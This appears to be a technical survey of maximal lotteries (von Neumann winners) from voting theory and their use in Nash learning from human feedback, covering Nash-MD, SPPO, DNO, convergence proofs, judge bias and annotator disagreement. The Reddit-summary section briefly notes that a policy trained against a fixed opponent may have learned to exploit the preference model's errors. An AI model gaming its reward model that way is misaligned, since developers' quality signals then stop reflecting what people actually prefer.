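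The lottery can also arise without anyone calculating it. Brandl and Brandt (2021) describe an urn of balls, each labelled with an item. A random voter draws two balls, picks the item they prefer, relabels the other ball to match, and returns both to the urn. Occasionally, a random ball gets a random label, so no item disappears for good. They prove that the picks over a long run approximate a von Neumann winner. With 9,000 balls and rare random relabelling, the urn in the running example would spend most of its time near 1,000 As, 2,000 Bs and 6,000 Cs.

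### Separate discoveries

The French mathematician Germain Kreweras proposed a version of the lottery in 1965 as a way around Condorcet's paradox. His version used only which item wins each pair, so every victory counts the same. In the running example, it gives each item a weight of 1/3. A beats this lottery 57% of the time, so the lottery doesn't win at least half the time against every item.

Fishburn developed the idea independently in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons* (1984). Voting theorists use his term for the resulting lottery, "maximal lottery". His payoff can be any of a family of functions of the margin, including Kreweras's and the one used here. He also showed that the lottery never selects an item if there is another item that every voter prefers to it.

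In 1993, Gilbert Laffond, Jean-François Laslier and Michel Le Breton returned to the win-or-lose version, called a tournament game, in which a player scores 1 if the item they name beats the opponent's and −1 if it loses. They proved that the equilibrium is unique. They called the set of items it uses the "bipartisan set", because two political parties competing for a majority would choose their platforms from it.

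In *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, Brandl, Brandt and Stricker prove that only payoffs proportional to the margins always avoid weights that could be changed to make every voter better off. They give a case with five voters and nine items in which the win-or-lose version weights all nine equally, even though all five voters would be better off if the weight on three of the items moved to three others.

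Mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists rediscovered versions of the lottery over the following decades. Dudík and colleagues named it the "von Neumann winner" in 2015. They wanted a goal for learning from comparisons that did not assume a Condorcet winner. Wang, Liu and Jin adopted the same goal in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) for reinforcement learning from preferences that no reward function fits.

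### The case from axioms

In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) argue for the lottery from two requirements on voting rules. Population-consistency requires that if two separate groups of voters would each choose the same lottery, the combined group chooses it too. Composition-consistency concerns similar items, such as versions of one proposal, that every voter ranks next to one another. Adding versions of one proposal should not change the chances of the other proposals, and the versions should divide their proposal's chance in the same proportions as if they were the only options.

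The von Neumann winner meets both requirements. When two groups of voters merge, the new margins are weighted averages of the old ones, so a lottery that has no negative margin in either group has none in the combined group. For similar items, we can find the lottery with one version standing in for all of them, then split that version's weight among all the versions using the von Neumann winner among them. The result has no negative margin against items outside the group, because each of those items has the same margin against every version. It also has none against the versions themselves, because the second lottery has no negative margin against any of them.

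The harder part of the theorem is that no other rule meets both requirements, given mild conditions such as continuity. No rule without randomization meets both. Borda's rule is population-consistent but not composition-consistent, and the reverse is true of several rules that always elect the Condorcet winner. Brandl and colleagues therefore suggest that the lottery could resolve the dispute between Borda and Condorcet, since it always chooses a Condorcet winner if there is one and keeps the defining property of Borda's rule.

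Random dictatorship, which picks a voter at random and adopts that voter's favourite, satisfies population-consistency but not composition-consistency. With the 20 voters from the running example in the first section, it chooses A 40% of the time, B 15% and C 45%. Even when there is a Condorcet winner, it can choose another item.

The original proof treated an electorate as a set of fractions instead of individual voters. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, extend the theorem to finite numbers of voters and show that it depends on an unlimited supply of possible items. With a finite supply of at least four items, other rules can satisfy both requirements.

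These theorems are about voters with consistent rankings. A game such as chess has no voters to merge, so the argument for the lottery there depends more on its guarantee of winning at least half the time.

### Objections

The most obvious objection is that chance decides the outcome. The guarantee of winning half the time applies only before the draw. In the running example, the lottery draws B 22% of the time, and 80% of the voters would then rather have had A. If C were always chosen, at most 55% would prefer another item. In the worst case, the lottery does only five percentage points better than C, and people who dislike leaving a decision to chance might reasonably give that up.

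Brandl and colleagues accept that a lottery would be highly controversial in a presidential election. They think it more suitable for frequent, low-stakes decisions, such as where coworkers have lunch or which song an internet radio station plays next. The weights can also be used to divide a budget or time, which requires no draw. Chance matters only when there is no Condorcet winner or there are ties. Brandl and colleagues cite a review of 37 empirical studies that found Condorcet's paradox possible but probably not widespread.

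When the lottery does randomize, it usually involves few items. Dudík and colleagues computed it for more than a million tables of comparisons between search-ranking methods. Nearly all the lotteries used one or three items, and none used more than five. For random tables, however, Brandt notes that the lottery uses half of all the items on average.

Another complaint is that an item's weight can fall when its support rises. Suppose A's support against B rises from 80% to 90%. A's weight falls from 1/9 to 1/11, while C's rises from 6/9 to 8/11, because a stronger A shifts weight to C, which beats A. B's weight is still twice A's, so A does not lose ground relative to B. Brandt lists as a general property that when one item gains support against another, the ratio of its weight to the other's never falls.

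Adding an item can also raise the weight of one that was losing. If only A and B are available, A gets all the weight, but adding C raises B's weight from 0 to 2/9. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives a three-voter example in which adding an item raises a losing item's weight from 0 to 1/3. In Thurstone's model, by contrast, a new option can only reduce the chance that an existing one ranks first. B's gain is easier to defend if the aim is to avoid being beaten, because C beats A and only B beats C.

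Small changes in the margins can change the lottery's weights a lot. In the running example, if C's chance against A fell from just above 50% to just below it, A's weight would jump from about 1/7 to 1. Sampling error can also cause large changes. With 100 comparisons per pair, about 13% of samples would show C beating both A and B, and the estimated lottery would then put all its weight on C. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which uses the lotteries to compare AI models, finds that modest changes in the mix of people whose preferences are counted can shift the weights even if no majority changes. It proposes choosing the lottery with the best worst-case performance over a range of plausible mixes.

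The guarantee is much more stable than the weights. If every estimated margin is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, the estimated lottery cannot lose to any item by a true margin of more than $\varepsilon$. In the samples where the lottery puts all its weight on C, C still beats B, its toughest opponent, 45% of the time. Unstable weights are therefore a bigger problem for ranking the items than for choosing one.

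The lottery may also give weight to items that do badly on average. In a five-item table from Dudík and colleagues, item 4 beats three of the other four and has the highest Borda score, 2.20. The von Neumann winner gives it no weight and instead puts 1/3 on each of items 1, 2 and 3, although item 1 scores only 1.78. Item 1 is included because it beats item 4 in 75% of their contests. Items 2 and 3 each beat item 4 40% of the time, so the lottery beats it 52% of the time.

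Whether this is a fault depends on the opponents. Someone who expects to face all five items equally often should choose item 4. But adding copies of an item can change the Borda scores, so the scores are arbitrary if the list of items is. Some evidence also suggests that the lottery is useful when the aim is to satisfy voters overall rather than to win contests. *Metric distortion* evaluates a voting rule by treating voters and candidates as points in a space. It divides the average distance from voters to the chosen candidate by the smallest such average for any candidate. Without randomization, no rule can guarantee a ratio below 3. According to *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026), every earlier rule that achieved a lower ratio mixed a maximal lottery, or an approximation to one, with another rule.

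## Training language models toward a Nash equilibrium

A language model can produce too many responses to list in a table, so we cannot find the von Neumann winner for a prompt by linear programming. But a policy is itself a lottery over responses, so Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed training the policy to become the von Neumann winner. In their game, the two players are policies that answer the same prompt, and the first player's payoff is the probability, according to a preference model, that people prefer its response. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by switching to another policy.

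### The penalty for leaving the reference model

A preference model is most accurate on responses like those in its training data. Munos and colleagues therefore penalise a policy $\pi$ for moving away from a reference policy $\mu$, usually the language model as it was before preference training. The payoff to the first player becomes

$$P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\mu) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi',\mu).$$

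Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that a response from $\pi$ beats one from $\pi'$, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\mu) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log(\pi(y)/\mu(y))$, is zero only when the two policies are identical. The opponent's penalty has a plus sign, so the two players' payoffs still add up to 1.

At equilibrium, each player's policy is the best reply to itself, which gives

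$$\pi^*(y) \propto \mu(y)\,\exp\bigl(P(y \succ \pi^*)/\tau\bigr).$$

Only one policy satisfies this equation. Suppose $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ both did. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives

$$\log\frac{\pi_1(y)}{\pi_2(y)} = \frac{P(y \succ \pi_1) - P(y \succ \pi_2)}{\tau} + \text{constant}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $\pi_1(y) - \pi_2(y)$ and summing over all responses turns the left side into $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1,\pi_2) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_2,\pi_1)$. The right side is zero because the margins are skew-symmetric and their contributions cancel in pairs. Both divergences must therefore be zero, so the policies are the same. Munos and colleagues use the same cancellation in their uniqueness proof. The equilibrium is unique even when items tie, although the game without a penalty can then have many equilibria.

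The penalty also changes the equilibrium. In the running example, if the reference policy picks A, B and C equally often, the equilibrium weights are as follows.

| Penalty $\tau$ | A | B | C | Toughest opponent's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 51% (C) |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 53% (C) |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 56% (A) |

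With a penalty, the policy no longer wins at least half the time against every item. The equilibrium condition only limits a response's chance of beating the policy to $1/2 + \tau\log(1/\mu(y))$. This limit is useful for three items but not for long texts. If the reference model gives each of a response's 100 tokens a probability of 1/3, $\log(1/\mu(y))$ is about 110. Even with $\tau = 0.008$, the value Munos and colleagues used in their experiments, the limit is above 1, so it doesn't restrict the response's chance of winning.

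### Why self-play circles

The simplest form of self-play applies the multiplicative-weights method from the previous section to the policy:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\,\exp\bigl(\eta\,P(y \succ \pi_t)\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size.

A short calculation shows why the current policy keeps circling even though the average over all rounds converges. Let $w$ be a von Neumann winner that uses every item, as in the running example, so that it ties with every item. Write $A(y,\pi_t)$ for the margin of $y$ against the current policy. One update changes the distance from $w$ by

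$$\mathrm{KL}(w,\pi_{t+1}) - \mathrm{KL}(w,\pi_t) = \log \sum_y \pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta A(y,\pi_t)} \;\ge\; 0.$$

The inequality holds because the policy's average margin against itself is zero, and the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. Every update therefore moves the policy further from $w$, unless the policy is already at $w$. With very small steps the distance hardly changes and the policy orbits $w$, while larger steps make it spiral outwards.

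We could still use the average of all the policies, but that would mean storing every version of the language model and picking one at random for each response. Averaging the networks' parameters avoids this, but the resulting model may not behave like the average of the policies. Researchers therefore look for methods with last-iterate convergence, in which the most recent policy itself approaches the equilibrium.

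### Nash-MD

Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, has this property for the penalised game. (MD stands for mirror descent, the family of methods to which the self-play update belongs.) Each round has three steps:

1. Mix the current policy with the reference policy: $\pi_t^\mu(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta_t\tau}\,\mu(y)^{\eta_t\tau}$.
2. Find each response's chance of beating this mixture, $P(y \succ \pi_t^\mu)$.
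3. Reweight the mixture: $\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t^\mu(y)\,\exp\bigl(\eta_t P(y \succ \pi_t^\mu)\bigr)$.

The mixture is geometric, so it averages log-probabilities. If a response has probability 0.5 under one policy and 0.005 under the other, an equal mixture gives it 0.05 before rescaling, whereas an ordinary average would give about 0.25. A response that is very unlikely under at least one policy is therefore still fairly unlikely under the mixture.

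The table compares the two methods on the running example, starting from equal weights. Self-play uses no penalty and a step size of 10. Nash-MD uses $\tau = 0.1$, a uniform reference policy and shrinking step sizes $\eta_t = 2/(\tau(t+2))$, which also start at 10. Each cell lists the weights of A, B and C.

| Updates | Self-play | Nash-MD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55, 0.12, 0.33 | 0.55, 0.12, 0.33 |
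| 2 | 0.50, 0.02, 0.48 | 0.50, 0.11, 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.30, 0.01, 0.69 | 0.46, 0.11, 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.14, 0.00, 0.86 | 0.44, 0.12, 0.45 |
| Equilibrium | 0.11, 0.22, 0.67 | 0.36, 0.16, 0.48 |

Both methods first favour A, but self-play then overshoots towards C and keeps circling. Nash-MD moves steadily towards its equilibrium, and the KL divergence between the two falls from 0.088 to 0.015 after four updates.

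Munos and colleagues prove that every round satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\pi_{t+1}) \le (1-\eta_t\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\pi_t) + 2\eta_t^2.$$

The factor $1-\eta_t\tau$ comes from mixing in the reference policy, and $2\eta_t^2$ is an error term from taking a finite step. The proof also produces the term $\eta_t\bigl(1/2 - P_\tau(\pi^* \succ \pi_t^\mu)\bigr)$, which is never positive because the equilibrium policy doesn't lose to any policy in the penalised game. With the shrinking step sizes, the distance after $T$ rounds is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$.

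This bound does not depend on the number of responses, but it is loose when the penalty is small. For $\tau = 0.1$, it guarantees a distance of 0.01 only after 80,000 rounds. Self-play can also converge to the penalised equilibrium if its updates include the penalty. Munos and colleagues cite a proof of this, but the speed in that proof depends on the smallest probability that the reference policy gives to any response it can produce, which is tiny for a language model.

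### Summarizing Reddit posts

Munos and colleagues tested a version of Nash-MD for neural networks on a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. For each post, the current policy writes one summary and a mixture of the current and initial policies writes another. A preference model compares them, and a gradient step makes the first summary more likely if it did well and less likely if it did badly. This version mixes the two policies token by token, which differs from mixing their probabilities for whole summaries. The weight on the initial policy, $\beta$, can be set freely instead of being tied to the step size.

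The researchers trained the preference model on 92,820 human comparisons. Its accuracy on test data peaked at about 78%, compared with 76% for a reward model of the same size. They then trained a policy with each method for 10,000 steps. To compare any two policies, they had a much larger model, PaLM 2 Large, judge 2,000 pairs of summaries. The table shows how often each policy beat the one trained on the reward model.

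| Weight on the initial policy, $\beta$ | Win rate against reward-trained policy |
|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (fixed opponent) | 14.8% |

The policy with $\beta = 0.125$ beat all 13 others, which makes it a Condorcet winner among the trained policies. The policy trained only against the initial policy beat that opponent 94% of the time but lost to nearly all the others, perhaps because it had learned to exploit the preference model's errors.

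These results are early evidence that the method can work, but they do not show that it beats reward-based training. The sampling error of each win rate is at most 2.3 points, yet the win rate falls by eight points and then rises by four between neighbouring values of $\beta$, so differences between training runs may be large. Munos and colleagues say they did not aim to show that the method was better, since the two approaches used different learned models and they had not tuned either extensively.

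The table of all pairings also contains a majority cycle. The reward-trained policy beats self-play 51.1% of the time, self-play beats a policy with averaged parameters 51.2% of the time, and that policy beats the reward-trained one 51.0% of the time. All three margins are within sampling error.

### Changing the opponent and the target

The self-play update is exact but impractical, because the probabilities must be rescaled to sum to 1 over all possible responses. In logarithms,

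$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)} = \eta\,P(y \succ \pi_t) - \log Z_t,$$

where $Z_t$ is the rescaling factor. The main practical methods differ in how they deal with $Z_t$ and in which opponent they use.

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) keeps the opponent fixed. Subtracting the equations for two responses to the same prompt cancels $Z_t$, so IPO fits the difference between the responses' log-ratios to the difference between their win rates against the opponent. The result is a best reply to that opponent, not an equilibrium. With a uniform opponent in the running example, IPO puts more weight on A as the penalty shrinks, even though C beats A 60% of the time.

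SPO and SPPO, two methods both named Self-Play Preference Optimization, replace the fixed opponent with the current policy. SPO samples several responses, compares them with one another and uses each response's win rate as its reward in an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. SPPO instead fits the log-ratio of each response to $\eta(\hat P(y \succ \pi_t) - 1/2)$, where $\hat P$ is the estimated win rate. This assumes that $\log Z_t$ is $\eta/2$, which is nearly true when most responses are about equally good.

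Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) turns each training round into a classification problem on pairs of responses. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) describe its theory and test its practical version in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. The theoretical version matches the predicted preference between two responses to a target based on their win rates against the current policy. If every round is solved exactly, each new policy beats the one before it, and the average of the policies converges to the equilibrium. But the policies can still cycle even if each beats the previous one, as in rock–paper–scissors.

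The practical version is much simpler, and the exact method's guarantees do not carry over to it. It samples five responses from the current policy, adds one from a stronger model, and has an AI annotator score all six from 0 to 6. It keeps pairs with a large difference in scores and trains on them with direct preference optimization (DPO), which assumes the Bradley–Terry model and makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

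*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) writes these methods in a common form, along with INPO, which measures changes from both the current and the reference policy. Its own method uses several earlier versions of the policy as opponents, to prevent the policy from adapting too closely to one. If the payoff is the average of the pairwise win rates, a symmetric equilibrium of this larger game satisfies the same equation as the two-player one, so the extra players change only how training reaches the equilibrium.

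Wu and colleagues tested the methods on a model with 9 billion parameters, Gemma 2, with GPT-5-mini as judge.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 50.15 | 44.97 |
| DPO | 54.35 | 45.63 |
| SPPO | 55.97 | 43.89 |
| INPO | 56.09 | 48.03 |
| Several earlier versions as opponents | 57.27 | 52.26 |

The lead over INPO is 1.2 points on AlpacaEval, which is small for a test with 805 prompts, and 4.2 points on Arena-Hard, another benchmark of open-ended requests. SPPO scored higher than DPO on AlpacaEval but lower on Arena-Hard.

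### Two standard learners

Wang and colleagues show that existing kinds of reinforcement learning can find a von Neumann winner. They give two learners separate copies of the same task. After each round, a person compares the two outcomes, and the learner with the preferred outcome receives a reward of 1 while the other receives 0. Each learner therefore faces an ordinary task, except that the rewards keep changing as its opponent improves.

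Existing algorithms for tasks with changing rewards keep regret low, meaning their total reward is not far below that of the best fixed policy. Wang and colleagues prove that if the two learners' regret after $K$ rounds is at most a constant times $\sqrt K$, they find an approximate von Neumann winner, and halving the error takes four times as many rounds.

This version requires preferences to depend only on the final state of the task. Language models meet this condition if we define the state as the text written so far, because the final state then contains the whole response. But the number of possible texts is enormous, and the efficient algorithms that Wang and colleagues cite need few states or a simple mathematical structure. The reduction therefore does not provide a practical training method, although it shows that preferences without a score pose no new problem in principle.

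If preferences do come from a score, the reduction is simpler. An interface between the person and the learner keeps the reward functions that fit the comparisons so far, and requests a new comparison only when those functions differ on an outcome. The number of comparisons then does not grow with the amount of training the learner needs.

### Faster convergence of the last policy

Self-play cycles because it reacts to an opponent that is about to change. The optimistic version corrects for this by counting the latest payoffs twice and subtracting the previous ones, which in effect predicts the next payoffs. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove that its last policy converges without a penalty if some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. After an initial phase, the error shrinks by a constant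 factor per round. The running example has such an equilibrium, but a prompt with some clearly bad responses would not, because the equilibrium gives those responses zero probability.

Extragradient methods take a trial step, measure the payoffs there, and then use those payoffs to take the real step from the original position. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, prove a similar rate for such a method in the penalised game. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) shows that, with a carefully chosen step size, the last policy of mirror descent can also converge, at a rate that adapts to additive structure in the preferences.

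These results assume that the payoffs are known. If the learner sees only the outcomes of individual contests, the last policy converges more slowly than the average. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) gives the best possible high-probability rate for the last policy as $t^{-1/4}$ after $t$ contests, against $t^{-1/2}$ for the average. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 would take 100 million contests for the last policy and 10,000 for the average. If the learner also sees what the opponent played, the paper's algorithm achieves $t^{-1/2}$ for the last policy too. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) also achieves the best possible dependence on the number of actions, up to logarithmic factors. In preference training both responses are always visible, so the faster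 rate is the relevant one.

A learner that compares only its own samples may also never generate a good response that the reference model rarely produces. In related methods, the data needed can grow exponentially as the penalty weakens. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) removes this exponential dependence by adding a policy designed to explore.

### Payoffs that penalise bad matchups

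Horwitz and colleagues also replace the payoff, a response's average chance of beating the opponent's responses, with measures that give more weight to the responses it does badly against. In the running example, all three items tie on average with the von Neumann winner, but A's chance of winning ranges from 40% to 80% depending on which item the lottery draws, while C's ranges from 45% to 60%. A payoff that penalises this variation would favour C over A.

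In their safety experiments, a policy wins on a prompt only if a judge prefers its response and the response is safer than the opponent's. On the worst 12.5% of randomly chosen prompts, the best risk-sensitive policy won 37.1% of the time (± 9.5), compared with 27.1% (± 12.3) for the same method with ordinary payoffs. On the worst prompts from the most severe safety category, the win rates were 60.9% and 57.2%. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because the worst 12.5% of 100 samples is only about a dozen and the policy was the best of five risk-sensitive versions.

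### Win probabilities or log-odds

Zhang and colleagues' General Preference Optimization uses log-odds instead of win probabilities as the payoff, which moves the equilibrium. In a three-item cycle, each item's weight is proportional to the payoff between the other two. In the running example, those payoffs are 0.20, 0.41 and 1.39, so the weights are about 0.10 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.70 for C, compared with 0.11, 0.22 and 0.67 with win probabilities.

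B beats the new lottery 50.5% of the time, so the lottery no longer wins at least half the time against every item. The difference is larger when one contest is nearly certain. If A beat B 99.9% of the time, the log-odds lottery would put 92% of its weight on C, and B would beat it 53% of the time. Log-odds payoffs are also sensitive to errors in confident predictions. Raising a predicted probability from 99% to 99.9% increases the log-odds from 4.6 to 6.9 but hardly changes the margin.

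Ordinary reward-based training also uses the log-odds scale, because under Bradley–Terry the average log-odds between two policies' responses equals the difference between their average rewards. Both scales identify the same best single response, but they can favor different policies when something, such as a penalty, forces the policy to mix responses.

Munos and colleagues give an example in which three responses have rewards of 0, log 9 and log 2, and the policy must choose the first response exactly twice as often as the second. A policy that picks the first two responses with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 has an average reward of 0.73, while always picking the third gives 0.69, but the third response beats that mixture 50.5% of the time. Maximising reward and maximising the chance of winning are therefore different goals even when the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly.

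Average reward also depends on the curve that turns scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues prove that if this curve is unknown, comparisons may not determine which policy has the highest average reward, even when only two curves are possible.

### Cycles, fresh data or the judge

Several of these methods score higher than DPO or reward-based training, but not necessarily because they handle cycles. Tsai and colleagues' experiments with DNO show how many other explanations are possible. They measured length-controlled win rates against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0.

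| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 31.7% | 6.8% |
| DPO on an existing dataset | 37.0% | 7.1% |
| DNO, one round | 39.0% | 9.9% |
| DNO, three rounds | 45.3% | 18.4% |

GPT-4o was both the judge and the opponent in this evaluation, and it had also scored the training responses and written the example added to each set. Tsai and colleagues cite research finding that judges favour models trained on their own output. When they replaced GPT-4o as annotator with a large open-weight model from the same family as the policy, Llama kept 62% of its gain and Mistral 82%. Against an older opponent, GPT-4-0613, Llama kept only 45%. Some of the original gain may therefore reflect GPT-4o's preferences as a judge, although GPT-4o may also have been a more accurate annotator than its replacement. Mistral's responses grew from 1,375 to 7,506 characters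 on average, and the length adjustment may not fully correct for this.

Fresh data is another likely cause. DNO trains on responses from the current policy, while the DPO baseline used responses from older models. Tsai and colleagues cite a comparison that attributes the advantage of online training mainly to sampling from the current policy. Their own runs do not isolate this effect, because DNO also learned from GPT-4o's responses. Variants of DNO scored 6 to 10 points lower when they left out those responses, did not reuse earlier pairs, or used only GPT-4o's responses as positive examples. Each configuration was trained only once, so smaller differences are hard to interpret.

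Fresh comparisons can give a single-score model some of the benefits of the game. A Bradley–Terry fit matches win totals, so the reward reproduces each response's average win rate against the policy that generated the data, as Munos and colleagues prove. If we refit the reward after every update, it ranks responses by how well they do against the current policy, as self-play does. In the running example, a reward fitted to equal numbers of each item ranks A first and, if frozen, would keep pushing the policy towards A. If we instead refit the reward once the policy has shifted to 80% A and 10% each of B and C, it ranks C first. At the von Neumann winner, every item wins half the time, so the refitted reward is the same for all three.

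Cycles cannot explain the gains in some of these experiments, because the training signal contained none. DNO's annotator gives each response to a prompt one score, so its preferences always form an order. Wu and colleagues took their preferences from a reward model, which also cannot produce cycles. Their method might still make training more stable, but its lead over DPO is not evidence that human preferences are intransitive.

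A cleaner test keeps the training method and the judge fixed and changes only whether the preference model can represent cycles. Zhang et al. and Huang et al. both ran this kind of test with SPPO. Allowing cycles did not consistently raise length-controlled win rates across the two studies.

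## What equilibrium policies do when people disagree

Preference labels usually come from many people who disagree, and training has to turn those labels into a single policy. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) treat this as a separate election for each prompt. The possible responses are the candidates, the annotators are the voters, and the trained policy is a lottery over the candidates. Reward-based training and equilibrium training then amount to different voting rules that can choose different responses from the same votes.

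### Reward training as a Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda score if the data cover all pairs equally often. This is because the fit reproduces each response's actual win total, and a higher reward means a higher total.

Suppose three of five people rank three colours in the order blue, red, green, and the other two rank them red, green, blue. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner and the equilibrium policy always picks it. But everyone prefers red to green, which gives red a Borda score of 1.4, against 1.2 for blue and 0.4 for green. The fitted reward therefore ranks red first and predicts that red beats blue 58% of the time, although only 40% of people prefer red to blue.

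Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, on 2,048 simulated comparisons from this population, all for one prompt asking for a favourite colour. The reward-trained policy almost always answered red, and a policy trained by self-play almost always answered blue. When green was not an option, both answered blue. With Condorcet's symmetric cycle, self-play gave each colour about a third of the time, while the reward-trained policy settled on green, although the cycle favours no colour. These runs confirm the theory for three one-word answers, but they do not show how often the two methods would differ on ordinary prompts. *Distortion in Online Voting* shows that a new option can also change the equilibrium if it creates a cycle.

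Adding copies of a response can also change which response gets the highest reward. In this example, replacing the single shade of blue with four interchangeable shades would move blue ahead of red. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so the equilibrium's resistance to copies is useful in practice.

### A 51% majority

Suppose there are two responses, A and B, and 51% of people prefer A. Without a penalty, the equilibrium policy gives A every time, and the other 49% never get the response they prefer. Maximising a fitted reward has the same result, because A's reward is higher by $\log(51/49) = 0.04$. Neither policy would change if the majority were 99%.

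A penalty for leaving the reference policy $\mu$ softens this outcome. A's chance of beating any mixture of the two responses is 0.01 higher than B's, so the equilibrium condition from the previous section becomes

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\mu(A)}{\mu(B)}\,e^{0.01/\tau}.$$

With an even reference policy, B gets 22% at $\tau = 0.008$, the value Munos and colleagues used, and less than 0.01% at $\tau = 0.001$. If the reference policy gave B 90% of the time, B would still get 72% at $\tau = 0.008$. If the majority for A grew from 51% to 60%, B would get almost nothing with an even reference policy. The penalty therefore preserves the minority's response only when the vote is very close or the reference model already favours that response.

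### Cycles among many responses

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, ask how often disagreement leads to a mixed policy. Without ties or a penalty, the equilibrium is a single response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. A reward can rank the responses as every majority does exactly when there is no majority cycle.

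With three responses, cycles are uncommon. If every way of dividing the population among the six possible rankings is equally likely, the probability of a cycle is about 6%. With many responses, cycles become almost certain under the assumptions of Liu and colleagues, who suppose that $m \ge 3$ labelers each draw a random ranking of $n$ responses from a Luce model. In this model, each response has a weight, and a labeler picks the top response with probability proportional to the weights, then picks the next from those that remain in the same way, and so on. If the weights stay within fixed bounds, the probability that there is no cycle falls exponentially as $n$ grows. For odd $m$, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls like $n^{-(m-1)/(m+1)}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is $n^{-1/2}$ for three labelers and $n^{-2/3}$ for five.

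Liu and colleagues' theorem does not quite support their conclusions that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences and that equilibrium training is likely to preserve minority views. In the Luce model, a labeler ranks response $i$ above response $j$ with probability $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$, where the $\lambda$'s are the weights. This is the Bradley–Terry model, so a reward describes the underlying probabilities exactly. The cycles in the theorem come from using a small panel's votes as the preferences of the whole population.

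For example, suppose one response is so good that a labeler ranks it above any given rival 99% of the time. With three labelers and 10,000 rivals, we should expect about three of the rivals to beat it by a majority by chance. If no two weights are equal, adding enough labelers would make the cycles disappear, so the theorem describes a problem with small panels. Cycles persist in a large population only when people disagree in the way Condorcet's voters do. The careful test of AI judges described earlier found cycles on fewer than 3% of instructions.

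Even a mixed policy does not represent people in proportion to their numbers. In the running example, 40% of the voters rank A first, but the equilibrium gives A only 11% of the time.

### Matching the spread of preferences

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, examine whether a different payoff could preserve more of the disagreement. They replace each win probability $P_{ij}$ with $\Psi(P_{ij})$ for some function $\Psi$. If $\Psi$ is continuous at 1/2 and there are no ties, the equilibrium is sure to stay within the smallest set of responses that beat everything outside it exactly when

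$$\Psi(t) + \Psi(1-t) = 2\Psi(1/2) \quad\text{and}\quad \Psi(t) < \Psi(1/2) \text{ for } t < 1/2.$$

This property holds for both win probabilities and log-odds, so it does not depend on the exact payoff. It can fail if the order of the responses affects a preference model's output, because the model's two probabilities for a pair may then not add up to 1.

Shi and colleagues then consider a policy that matches the spread of preferences. Under Bradley–Terry with rewards $r$, the target is $\pi^*(y) \propto e^{r(y)}$, which gives A 51% and B 49% in the two-response case. They prove that no smooth $\Psi$ makes this target the unique equilibrium in general. The proof covers every game in which the payoff $\alpha_{ij}$ for $i$ against $j$ is a smooth function $f$ of $\pi^*_i/\pi^*_j$, the same for any number of responses, and every response has the same payoff $C$ against itself. For $\pi^*$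 to be the only equilibrium, it must earn the same amount against every response:

$$\sum_i \pi^*_i \alpha_{ij} = t \quad\text{for every } j.$$

For this to hold for every possible target, $f$ must have the form $f(x) = C + C_2(1/x + n - 1)$. The formula contains $n$, the number of possible responses, which a developer does not know for a language model. Setting $C_2 = 0$ removes $n$ but makes every payoff equal, so every policy is an equilibrium.

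The theorem does not cover games with a penalty. In reward-based training, the penalised solution is $\pi(y) \propto \mu(y)e^{r(y)/\tau}$, which equals the target if the reference policy $\mu$ is uniform and $\tau = 1$. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work that achieves matching by modifying the penalty, and leave open whether a similar change would work for equilibrium training.

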